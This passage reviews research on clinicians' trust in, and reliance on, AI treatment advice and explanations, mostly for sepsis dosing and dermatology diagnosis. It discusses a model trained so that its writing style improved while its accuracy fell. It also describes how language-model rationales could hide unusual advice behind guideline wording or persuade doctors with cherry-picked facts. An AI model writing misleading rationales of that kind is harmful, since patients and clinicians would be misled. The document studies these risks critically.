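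The outcome here is trust, not whether clinicians made correct decisions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that reliance (d) rose by the same 39.6 percentage points as trust, for right and wrong advice alike, and that clinicians are right 60% of the time on their own (h). The formula d·(a − h) then gives about 79 more correct decisions per 1,000 if the advice is right 80% of the time (a), and about 40 fewer if it is right half the time.

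Fact-checking also doesn't show why the system made its recommendation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, which describes the method, presents the checking as user-facing and separate from the language model's internal reasoning. The paper states that it does not analyze every aspect of trustworthiness.

Like checking a rationale against the chart, fact-checking could pass every claim about the woman with pneumonia without settling whether she needs more fluid first. It would be more useful for catching a false claim, such as the statement that SepsisAgent's patient had no acute kidney injury, if the checker compared the text with the patient's chart as well as with guidelines.

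Clinicians may also trust a system that cites sources because its answers are better. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves source passages and previews them beside its answers. Over ten rounds of cancer cases, they trusted UroBot more. But they also judged 73% of its recommendations correct, against 50% of ChatGPT's, and 28% of ChatGPT's citations did not exist or were outdated. Their greater trust in UroBot was reasonable, but the study can't show how much of it came from the citations rather than the better answers.

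### Clearer writing around a wrong answer

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* that ratings of style can improve even as an answer gets worse. They used an RL method called ClinMPO to train the language model Qwen3-8B on psychiatric exam questions. A second model supplied the reward by scoring each response on criteria that psychiatrists had set: accuracy and completeness, clarity and concision, and organization and coherence.

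Three clinicians then rated pairs of rationales, one from before training and one from after, for 521 questions. They didn't know which was which. The average changes depended on what had happened to the final answer:

| Answer before and after training | Accuracy | Clarity | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong both times | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
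| Right, then wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

The accuracy score combines five kinds of error, so the sizes are not comparable across columns. The bottom row covers the questions where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The clinicians rated the new text clearer and better organized than the old but marked it down heavily for accuracy, so the better writing did not hide the mistake from them.

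That is a good sign, but the conditions favored the clinicians. They saw a correct version beside the wrong one and rated accuracy separately, which prompted them to look for errors. A physician at the bedside gets one paragraph and decides whether to follow the advice. If she judges the paragraph only as a whole, its clarity may make her more likely to accept the dose.

The training may favor style over accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared the reward model's preferences with the clinicians' on the same 521 pairs. When both had a preference, they agreed on clarity in all 152 pairs and on organization in 70 of 72, but on accuracy in only 147 of 205. A language model trained to maximize this reward therefore gets a more reliable signal for clarity than for accuracy. Clarity improved in 63.9% of the 521 questions, while the trained model answered only 32.35% of the full test set correctly,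 though the researchers had chosen questions that many models get wrong. Developers who use physicians' ratings to train a model to write rationales could run into the same problem.

None of the three scales measures faithfulness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rationales do not directly measure a model's internal computation and call for tests that alter the input.

### What clinicians say in interviews

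Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed each a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the same correct prediction. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently.

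When two such lists disagree about the main factor, at least one of them is probably a poor guide to what the model relied on. The clinicians were not much concerned about this. They cared whether the prediction was accurate, and several pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. They judged explanations by plausibility rather than faithfulness, trusting an explanation more when it matched their own view of the patient. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth".

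Their tolerance makes sense for a warning. If the alert is right, the nurse examines the patient and finds out what is wrong, and the listed factors matter little after that. Over some months, the staff can also learn how often the alerts come true. Rahman and colleagues suggest that explanations matter most when a tool is new, before clinicians have learned how well it performs.

This is much harder to learn about treatment advice, because the doctor never sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment. A patient who recovers on the recommended norepinephrine might also have recovered on more fluid. One of the senior doctors made a similar distinction, trusting such a tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses. All the predictions in the interviews were also correct. Rahman and colleagues recommend studying plausible predictions that conflict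 with a clinician's own reasoning, which is when an explanation is most needed.

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, about a tool for predicting when treatment will fail. One doctor would open the explanation if the predicted risk differed from the doctor's own estimate, but probably not if the two agreed. This saves time, but a clinician who works this way will probably not read the explanation when the system makes the same mistake they do. For example, if both favored fluid for a patient whose lungs were already filling, the clinician would probably miss an explanation that revealed the error.

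Others at the clinic wanted the explanation because it could suggest something to do. One said that if the tool attributed part of a patient's risk to homelessness, a social worker could try to find them housing. That is a sensible use, but however plausible the explanation sounds, it helps only if the attribution reflects how the tool estimated the risk and if housing affects the outcome.

The survey from the same clinic shows that a trust score may have little to do with a system's performance. Staff rated their trust in the tool at an average of 3.96 out of 5, but they had used only a mock-up with three patients, and the researchers had told them that its risk levels were placeholders. Since there was no running model whose accuracy they could judge, they were presumably rating the design, the idea and perhaps the people who had built it.

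Haas and colleagues asked 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany to compare three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. The first was a bar chart of feature attributions. The second was a table of counterfactuals, which listed changes to the patient's laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk. The third was a short rule in words based on two laboratory values.

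Twelve of the 15 physicians ranked the chart first, and ten ranked the written rule last. They found the rule quick to read but too simple, and several said it told them nothing new. One cardiologist said that "visualization beats text" in everyday practice. This is weak evidence about language-model rationales because the text was a fixed rule, not a model's paragraph, but it suggests that developers should compare a paragraph with a simple chart before assuming clinicians want prose.

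The table of counterfactuals drew the most positive comments about trust, from 12 participants, compared with 11 for the chart. Yet six participants at first misread its rows as the same patient's values over time. Some also mistook the table for a guide to treatment, but the model had learned which laboratory values go with worsening heart failure, not what happens when a doctor changes them. One cardiologist warned that a colleague might give a blood transfusion because the table linked higher hemoglobin to lower risk. A language model could easily make this confusion worse by changing "the predicted risk is lower with higher hemoglobin" to "raising hemoglobin would reduce the risk", which reads more smoothly but isn't supported by the data.

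### The same average can hide opposite results

Average trust, like average adherence, does not show whether clinicians trust the correct recommendations. If 800 of 1,000 recommendations were correct, the 66.5% in Adams and colleagues' trial could mean that clinicians trust 640 correct and 25 incorrect ones, or 480 correct and 185 incorrect ones.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting trust in right and wrong advice separately, as Yan and colleagues' figures partly allow. This is difficult for sepsis because nobody knows whether most doses are right. But some are clearly unsafe, such as a large volume of fluid for a patient whose lungs are already full of it. A study could include a few of these doses and test whether a rationale makes physicians more willing to accept them.

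Stated trust is also an uncertain guide to what clinicians will do. *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, a survey in gynecologic oncology, found median ratings of 7 for intention to test such a system and 6 for willingness to use it regularly, but only 4 for general trust in its recommendations. These physicians were ready to use a tool they trusted only moderately. That may be healthy if they check its recommendations, but a questionnaire can't establish whether they would still do so late in a night shift.

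Ratings and interviews are better at finding faults in an explanation than at showing that it is safe. With only 15 participants, Haas and colleagues found that clinicians misread a table, and Delphi's eight physicians raised the problem of missing factors. Developers can fix such faults before anyone relies on the system. To find out whether a rationale changes treatment, researchers have to record what a physician would prescribe before and after seeing the advice, as some have done in simulated intensive care.

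## Intensive-care simulations with reinforcement learning advice

In several experiments, intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors with advice from an RL agent, or advice made to look like it, and researchers recorded how the doses changed. Most of these studies come from a group at Imperial College London that includes Komorowski and other developers of the AI Clinician. The explanations were lists of variables, charts, predicted death rates, examples of past patients and, in one case, a description of Q-values in ordinary language. None were written by a language model. The results apply well to how doctors treat a dose from an agent, but a language model's fluent paragraph might persuade them more than these explanations did.

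### Eighty-six doctors and the AI Clinician's doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, of whom 31 were senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior. Each worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The main cases came from a set of 24 real patients. Every doctor saw some cases under each of four conditions:

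- the patient's data alone (the baseline)
- the data plus the spread of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data plus the AI Clinician's doses
- the data plus the AI Clinician's doses and an explanation

Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how far the dose for that patient moved from the baseline. They ignored direction, so 50 ml/h more and 50 ml/h less both counted as a shift of 50 ml/h. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added information had no effect.

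| What doctors saw besides the data | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | p | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI Clinician's doses changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 seconds with the doses alone, which was not a significant difference, so many may have done little more than glance at the explanation.

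The size of the shifts is harder to interpret. Two groups of doctors will rarely give the same average dose, even with identical information, and a measure that ignores direction counts every such difference as a shift. This probably explains why a shift of 70 ml/h can be far from statistically significant, and the advice may account for much less than 90 ml/h. The table also doesn't show that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the AI Clinician gave one number while the other doctors' doses appeared as a distribution, and the two often pointed to different amounts.

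The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a patient's group, and the explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This shows how the patient resembles the group, but not why the agent prefers a certain dose for that group. It may not even show what sets the group apart, since a sodium level near the average would rank high even if most other groups had the same average. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. A language model could easily have avoided that complaint by citing blood pressure and lactate, whether or not they had affected the recommended dose.

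Afterwards, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5, with trainees averaging 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the explained doses, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is indirect, because a doctor can follow a dose that looks right and still find the explanation useless. Closeness to the dose therefore does not measure how the explanation affected that doctor. On average, the doctors' low ratings were consistent with the explanations' lack of effect.

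### Taking half of the advice

Ratings and behavior diverged more clearly in an American study. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while working through four real patient cases. The researchers called the system "Sepsis-AI" in case participants knew about the debate over the original. For each patient, they chose a moment when the system's advice differed from what clinicians most often did.

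Participants treated one patient without advice. For the others, they saw the recommended doses, then the doses with a chart of feature attributions, and finally the doses with a ranking of five possible treatments. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the attribution chart than with the doses alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same changes to both drugs as the agent about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% without advice. The versions always came in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain part of the higher ratings.

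The think-aloud recordings help explain why agreement barely changed. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted at least some of it every time. Three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve accepted one drug but not the other, or changed the amount or timing, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One of them had no strong objection to a small dose of norepinephrine but would have started with fluid and added the drug a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond.

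This is sensible bedside practice, but it creates a problem specific to RL, because the agent's Q-value is for giving both recommended doses now. The estimate does not apply to giving fluid now and norepinephrine later. A rationale that argues only for giving both together does not help a doctor who wants to give just one. Reporting the Q-values of the nearest alternatives, such as the same fluid dose without norepinephrine, would be more useful where the records contain enough such patients to estimate them.

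### A simulated ward round with unsafe doses

Unlike these two studies, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included some advice that the researchers had designed to be wrong, and it moved the experiment to a physical simulation suite. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, read a paper chart and a vital signs monitor, and questioned a member of the research team playing a nurse. A screen then showed the recommended doses.

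The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. They told doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. According to the study's registration (Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*), they planned to describe a hypothetical system without mentioning the AI Clinician.

Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe. The advice for the first patient was always safe so that doctors would start with some trust in the system. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. Doctors prescribed before and after seeing the advice. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically,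 a question meant to separate safety concerns from mere disagreement.

Doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. Asking would probably have led someone to catch the error. However, doctors had already wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so not every request was a reaction to a suspicious dose. If these requests are excluded, about 13 unsafe doses would have gone ahead.

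A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept. Suppose instead that 5% of 1,000 recommended doses were unsafe and that doctors stopped doses at the same rates as in the simulation. They would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe doses and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the stopped doses would be unsafe, so a hospital that used overrides to find an agent's errors would mostly find safe doses that doctors disagreed with.

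Rejecting a dose did not always free doctors from its influence. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it. If a doctor first chooses 0.10 mcg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the system advises 0.60, and the doctor settles on 0.20, the score is 0.2. This doctor might well consider the advised dose dangerous enough to stop, but has still doubled the original prescription. The average score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had first chosen. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which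 might have reversed the change in a real unit.

### Nurses and colleagues

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had said whether to stop the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

The nurse's script is the closest thing in these experiments to a persuasive rationale, because the nurse used ordinary sentences to argue about an unsafe recommendation. Few doctors gave in, which is reassuring, but the conditions made it easier to resist. The nurse spoke only after the doctors had committed themselves, whereas a rationale appears with the dose. The script also covered the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. A rationale would discuss the patient's blood pressure and lactate, which a doctor may find harder to dismiss.

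Colleagues can also protect against bad advice. Junior doctors in the simulation asked for a senior opinion 70% of the time, and senior doctors did so 28% of the time. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) showed a small group of London doctors and nurses the AI Clinician's advice for one patient. A first-year doctor also preferred to ask a colleague, and would follow the advice on a night shift only if it seemed sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view. A senior nurse could not understand why the AI Clinician kept a small dose of vasopressor running after blood pressure had reached its target. Participants wanted a clear rationale for advice like this. However, if the colleague has read the same rationale, the second opinion is less independent than it seems.

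### Where the doctors looked

The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used these recordings to test whether doctors turn to an explanation when the advice looks wrong. The screen showed four explanations at once, one in each corner, and the researchers rotated their positions between patients:

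- a description in ordinary language of how far the recommended dose's Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the doses changed
- the five most important variables
- the three past patients who had most influenced the agent's training

Doctors' eyes came to rest on the screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. The researchers attribute almost all of this increase to the recommended dose itself. For the explanations, the averages were 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognized the bad doses from their own knowledge, without investigating why the system had recommended them.

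This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The average for the explanations rose by a quarter, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a real difference. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not help a doctor tell a good dose from a dangerous one. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. A fairer test of whether explanations help doctors catch errors would use an explanation that reveals the error, such as a false blood pressure reading.

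How much doctors looked at an explanation was also a poor guide to how much they valued it. They rated the explanations overall at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the examples of past patients at only 1.4. Yet they looked at those examples 6.1 times as much as expected from their share of the view, the highest ratio for any explanation. The ratio was 4.2 for the description of Q-values and 3.3 for the list of variables. The examples contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read than a chart. A doctor would likewise spend time reading a language model's paragraph even if it were useless.

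### No agreed right answer

Nobody can see how a sepsis patient would have done on a different treatment, so there is no check like the biopsy that can often show whether a radiologist or an AI system was right. In the 2023 prescribing experiment, a doctor who moved 90 ml/h towards the AI Clinician's dose may have improved the treatment or made it worse. The result therefore measures reliance but can't show whether it was appropriate. Doctors also disagreed with one another in the eye-tracking study, where a doctor's first choice of fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml/h.

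Researchers therefore ask experts to define which decisions are clearly wrong. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and earlier research to define four kinds of unsafe decision, then counts how often clinicians made them in the patient records used to develop the AI Clinician. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds.

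| Patient | Decision defined as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml/h of fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 mcg/kg/min) | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure of at least 75 mmHg, more than 10 litres of fluid retained, central venous pressure of at least 15 mmHg | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml/h) | 37.4% |

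Clinicians made two of the four types of "unsafe" decision more than half the time the situation arose. Some of these were probably mistakes, but patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less sick in other ways. The researchers suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low reading, which the rule would still count as "unsafe". Over the whole data set, the AI Clinician made 20,079 "unsafe" decisions and clinicians made 21,489. After the researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each one, it made 18,929.

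The simulation study also defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing. In a pilot, other doctors from the same institution agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. But "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and the participants would still have stopped 29% of the advice labeled safe. The 83% likewise covers only extreme doses. Doctors would presumably catch fewer errors if the dose were slightly too high for a patient with a weak heart, which is where they would most need an explanation.

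Developers build RL agents to do better than current practice, so an agent that always agreed with doctors would be safe by most experts' standards but would add nothing. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system's advice leads to better outcomes on average but is sometimes worse, and doctors get no context for telling when. A doctor who stops every unusual dose blocks the harmful ones but also loses any improvement the agent could have brought.

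Evaluations that compare an agent with clinicians can penalize improvement in the same way. Syfrah lists a planned randomized survey that will test whether an AI system's recommendations for sepsis and lung failure are safe, appropriate and indistinguishable from those of real clinicians. An agent that had found a better treatment would probably be easy to distinguish from clinicians, which would count against it on the third criterion.

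Doctors seem most willing to accept help in these uncertain areas. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians doubted that AI was useful for routine steps such as giving the first fluids, but were more open to it for later fluid and vasopressor decisions. A sample of five is only weak evidence, though the finding fits the think-aloud studies.

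### How a guideline can hide a departure

RL advice can differ substantially from usual practice, as it did with a recent agent for septic shock. Guidelines recommend norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and suggest considering a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. The *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* study (2025) trained an agent to decide when to start vasopressin. According to Lesnick's summary, the agent recommended the drug for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians had given it to 31%. The agent also recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 mcg/kg/min compared with 0.37 for clinicians. Patients whose treatment matched the agent's advice died less often, but this comparison has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's.

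Suppose a language model has to explain this agent's advice for a patient on 0.20 mcg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and its prompt contains the patient's data, the recommendation and the guidelines. It might write that blood pressure remains low despite norepinephrine and that guidelines suggest adding vasopressin in this situation. Both statements could be true, but the advice would look to the physician like routine care backed by a guideline, because the explanation omits that most doctors would have waited and that the case for starting this early comes from patterns in old records.

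If starting vasopressin early is harmful, the rationale has removed a warning sign that might have made the physician stop. If it is beneficial, the physician may accept the agent's advice for the wrong reason and then delay vasopressin in the next patient, because the rationale did not mention that the timing was important.

Doctors shown only a recommended dose notice when it departs from usual practice. Eight of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study expected the agent to follow guidelines. One objected to starting a vasopressor before fluid, saying "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Another was "rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI" after it suggested a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. They may have been rejecting good advice, but they at least knew it was unusual. A language model could have answered both objections with a few lines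 about blood flow to the organs.

Doctors sometimes supply their own reasons for following AI advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors in intensive-care training thought aloud about difficult sepsis cases with several kinds of AI information. The system found similar past patients and reported their treatments and outcomes; it was not an RL agent. Several doctors who were surprised by a recommendation came up with a new justification for it and then followed it. Another doctor was puzzled that similar patients seemed to do best without fluids or vasopressors, and worked out that a sedative might be causing this patient's low blood pressure. Surprise prompted this useful thinking, and a ready-made rationale could remove that surprise before a doctor starts to think.

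One remedy is to state openly that the advice departs from usual practice. In four cases in the 2026 study, doctors reconsidered their own plans after seeing that few clinicians had treated similar patients the way they intended to. A rationale for early vasopressin could likewise open with the fact that clinicians usually wait until the norepinephrine dose is higher, and add that no trial has tested the agent's timing. To write this, the language model would need information on clinicians' usual treatment as well as the agent's choice. However, this information may push doctors back towards usual practice when the agent has found something better.

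### Studies with real patients

Only trials can establish whether an agent's departures help, and none has yet done so for the AI Clinician. In a project called XP1, Imperial College London ran it in "shadow mode": off-duty doctors reviewed its advice on batches of recent patient data, and the advice could not affect anyone's care. According to the registration of the next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, the university plans to run the agent in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Doctors will record whether each recommended dose seems too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would stop the dose if a machine gave it automatically. The study is listed as not yet recruiting, with a target of 64 participants, no comparison group and no outcome that measures explanations.

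XP2 is meant to prepare for a large randomized trial. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (2026) also calls for randomized comparisons of AI treatment advice. In such a trial, researchers would not need to know the best dose for any one patient, because they could compare how many patients survived with the advice and without it.

Researchers could test explanations by giving some intensive-care units the recommended dose alone and others the dose with an explanation, but the trial would have to be very large. To detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% with the usual 80% power, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 6,000 in each group, and one that randomized whole units would need more. An explanation would probably have a smaller effect, so for now researchers can learn more from experiments in which they know which advice is wrong.

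## Randomized experiments that add or remove a written explanation

Researchers can isolate the effect of a written explanation by giving randomly assigned groups the same AI advice and showing the explanation to only some of them. If every case has a known answer, such as a biopsy result or an exam key, they can also tell whether the advice was correct. Most of the trials below concern diagnosis, and none uses an RL agent. In one, though, a language model had to justify the output of a separate program, as it would have to justify a dose recommended by an RL agent.

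### A language model explains another program's diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained image classifiers to recognize skin diseases and tested which explanations helped people use the predictions. (A different Xu led the work on altered exam questions.) Each participant saw the predictions in one of four forms:

- the bare prediction, with the classifier's confidence
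- a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction
- similar images that carried the predicted diagnosis
- a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images

For each of the four forms, some participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's from the start. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the resulting eight groups.

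GPT-4V explained the classifier's diagnoses and made none of its own. It received the image, the classifier's label, right or wrong, and a prompt to explain the reason for the diagnosis, list only criteria it was certain of and say nothing else. It had no information about what the classifier had based its label on. The language model in Kumar and colleagues' sepsis system seems to be in much the same position.

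The larger experiment asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles after a short tutorial. Each person judged 12 images, chosen so that the classifier labeled ten correctly and two incorrectly. Without help, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the AI.

| Form of the advice | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
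|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, the largest effects of any form in both cases. The extra harm was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.035), and the four forms did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. If a is the share of predictions that are right, the text beats the bare prediction when 4.8·a exceeds 6.5·(1 − a), or when a is above about 58%. The classifier was right 83% of the time, so the text did better on average.

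In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), one of the researchers points out that a wrong prediction hurts people more than a right one helps them. This is true in percentage points, but people did not necessarily find the wrong texts more convincing, because they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they were right about 70% of the time on both kinds of image, right predictions with explanations corrected about 44% of their errors (13.4 of 30.3 points), and wrong ones spoiled about 30% of their right answers (21.1 of 69.7 points). The images that the classifier got wrong were probably harder for people too, which would narrow the gap between these two rates.

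The wrong texts matched ambiguous features in the picture to the label and rarely described things that weren't there. For one irregular but harmless mole, which the classifier had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves did not match in shape. The mole was somewhat asymmetrical, and asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. A language model could similarly cite a lactate of 2.1 mmol/L, which is barely raised, to support almost any treatment for shock.

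Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, lay people benefited more from GPT-4V's text than from heat maps or similar images, and the gap was more noticeable when the dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly. When the classifier was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

### Did the physicians resist?

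The second experiment gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, without any patient history, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

The prediction alone helped these physicians most, raising accuracy by 25.8 points, and the language model's text helped least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant (p = 0.268). Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the text may have made no difference or done considerable harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much more than the prediction alone. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 has the same figures, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt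 clinical decision-making?* (2026).

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four groups. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors. That is possible, but the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those images correctly on their own, the 153 physicians together had about 44 correct answers that the AI could change to wrong ones, or 11 for each form of advice. Physicians who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis were also relying on bad advice, but this didn't change their accuracy. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

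A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that training protects people. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But part of this comparison depends on who counts as "deferential." Xu and colleagues apply that label to participants whose right answers were all on images that the classifier also got right. A physician who ignored the AI could easily meet this definition. With an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, such a physician would miss both of two wrongly classified images 78% of the time. The label therefore partly measures low skill, which may help explain why deferential physicians were also less accurate before they saw the AI.

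One result does favor the text. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the text, compared with 0.08 without AI. Confidence stayed in line with accuracy even when the classifier was wrong, whereas the other forms of advice made the match worse. A physician who is unsure about the cases they are likely to get wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, so this could prevent errors even if the first diagnosis is no better.

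### Seeing the advice first

Doctors will often see a treatment recommendation and its rationale before they have decided anything themselves. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this by varying whether participants saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. Among physicians given the language model's text, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, the largest rise for any form of advice. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant.

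The physicians' figure is based on few people. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. The figure also shares the weakness of the deference measure.

Whether participants first answered alone or with the AI made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Everyone answered twice per image. Those who began alone saw the AI before answering again, and those who began with the AI had to reconsider after it disappeared from the screen. In their second answers, the two groups' accuracy differed by about 2 points among physicians and less than 1 among lay people, and neither difference was significant. The chance to reconsider may have undone some of the AI's influence. Doctors would not have that chance if a hospital system left its recommendation on the screen.

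These mixed results explain why two universities described the study so differently. Zewe's article for MIT, based on the accuracy scores, reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians and that they did best with the bare prediction, but it omits that this lead was not significant. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes physicians as resilient, but less so when the AI's suggestion comes first, especially with text. That description reflects the deference measure and leaves out that final accuracy was the same in both orders. The preprint's abstract goes further than either article, describing worse outcomes for both groups when a wrong suggestion came first. The safest reading is that seeing the AI first may make physicians depend on it more, and that 12 images per person were too few to show whether this reduces accuracy.

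### Step-by-step text for radiologists

A trial with radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict all this. It included 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. In this trial, a single language model, GPT-4, both made the diagnoses and explained them.

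The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. Another saw an answer from GPT-4, about 63 words long, that named a diagnosis and gave little or no reasoning. A third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the last saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The list and the argument were each about 200 words long.

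The radiologists who saw the step-by-step text were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer (p = 0.040). Neither the brief answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors find and correct a model's mistakes.

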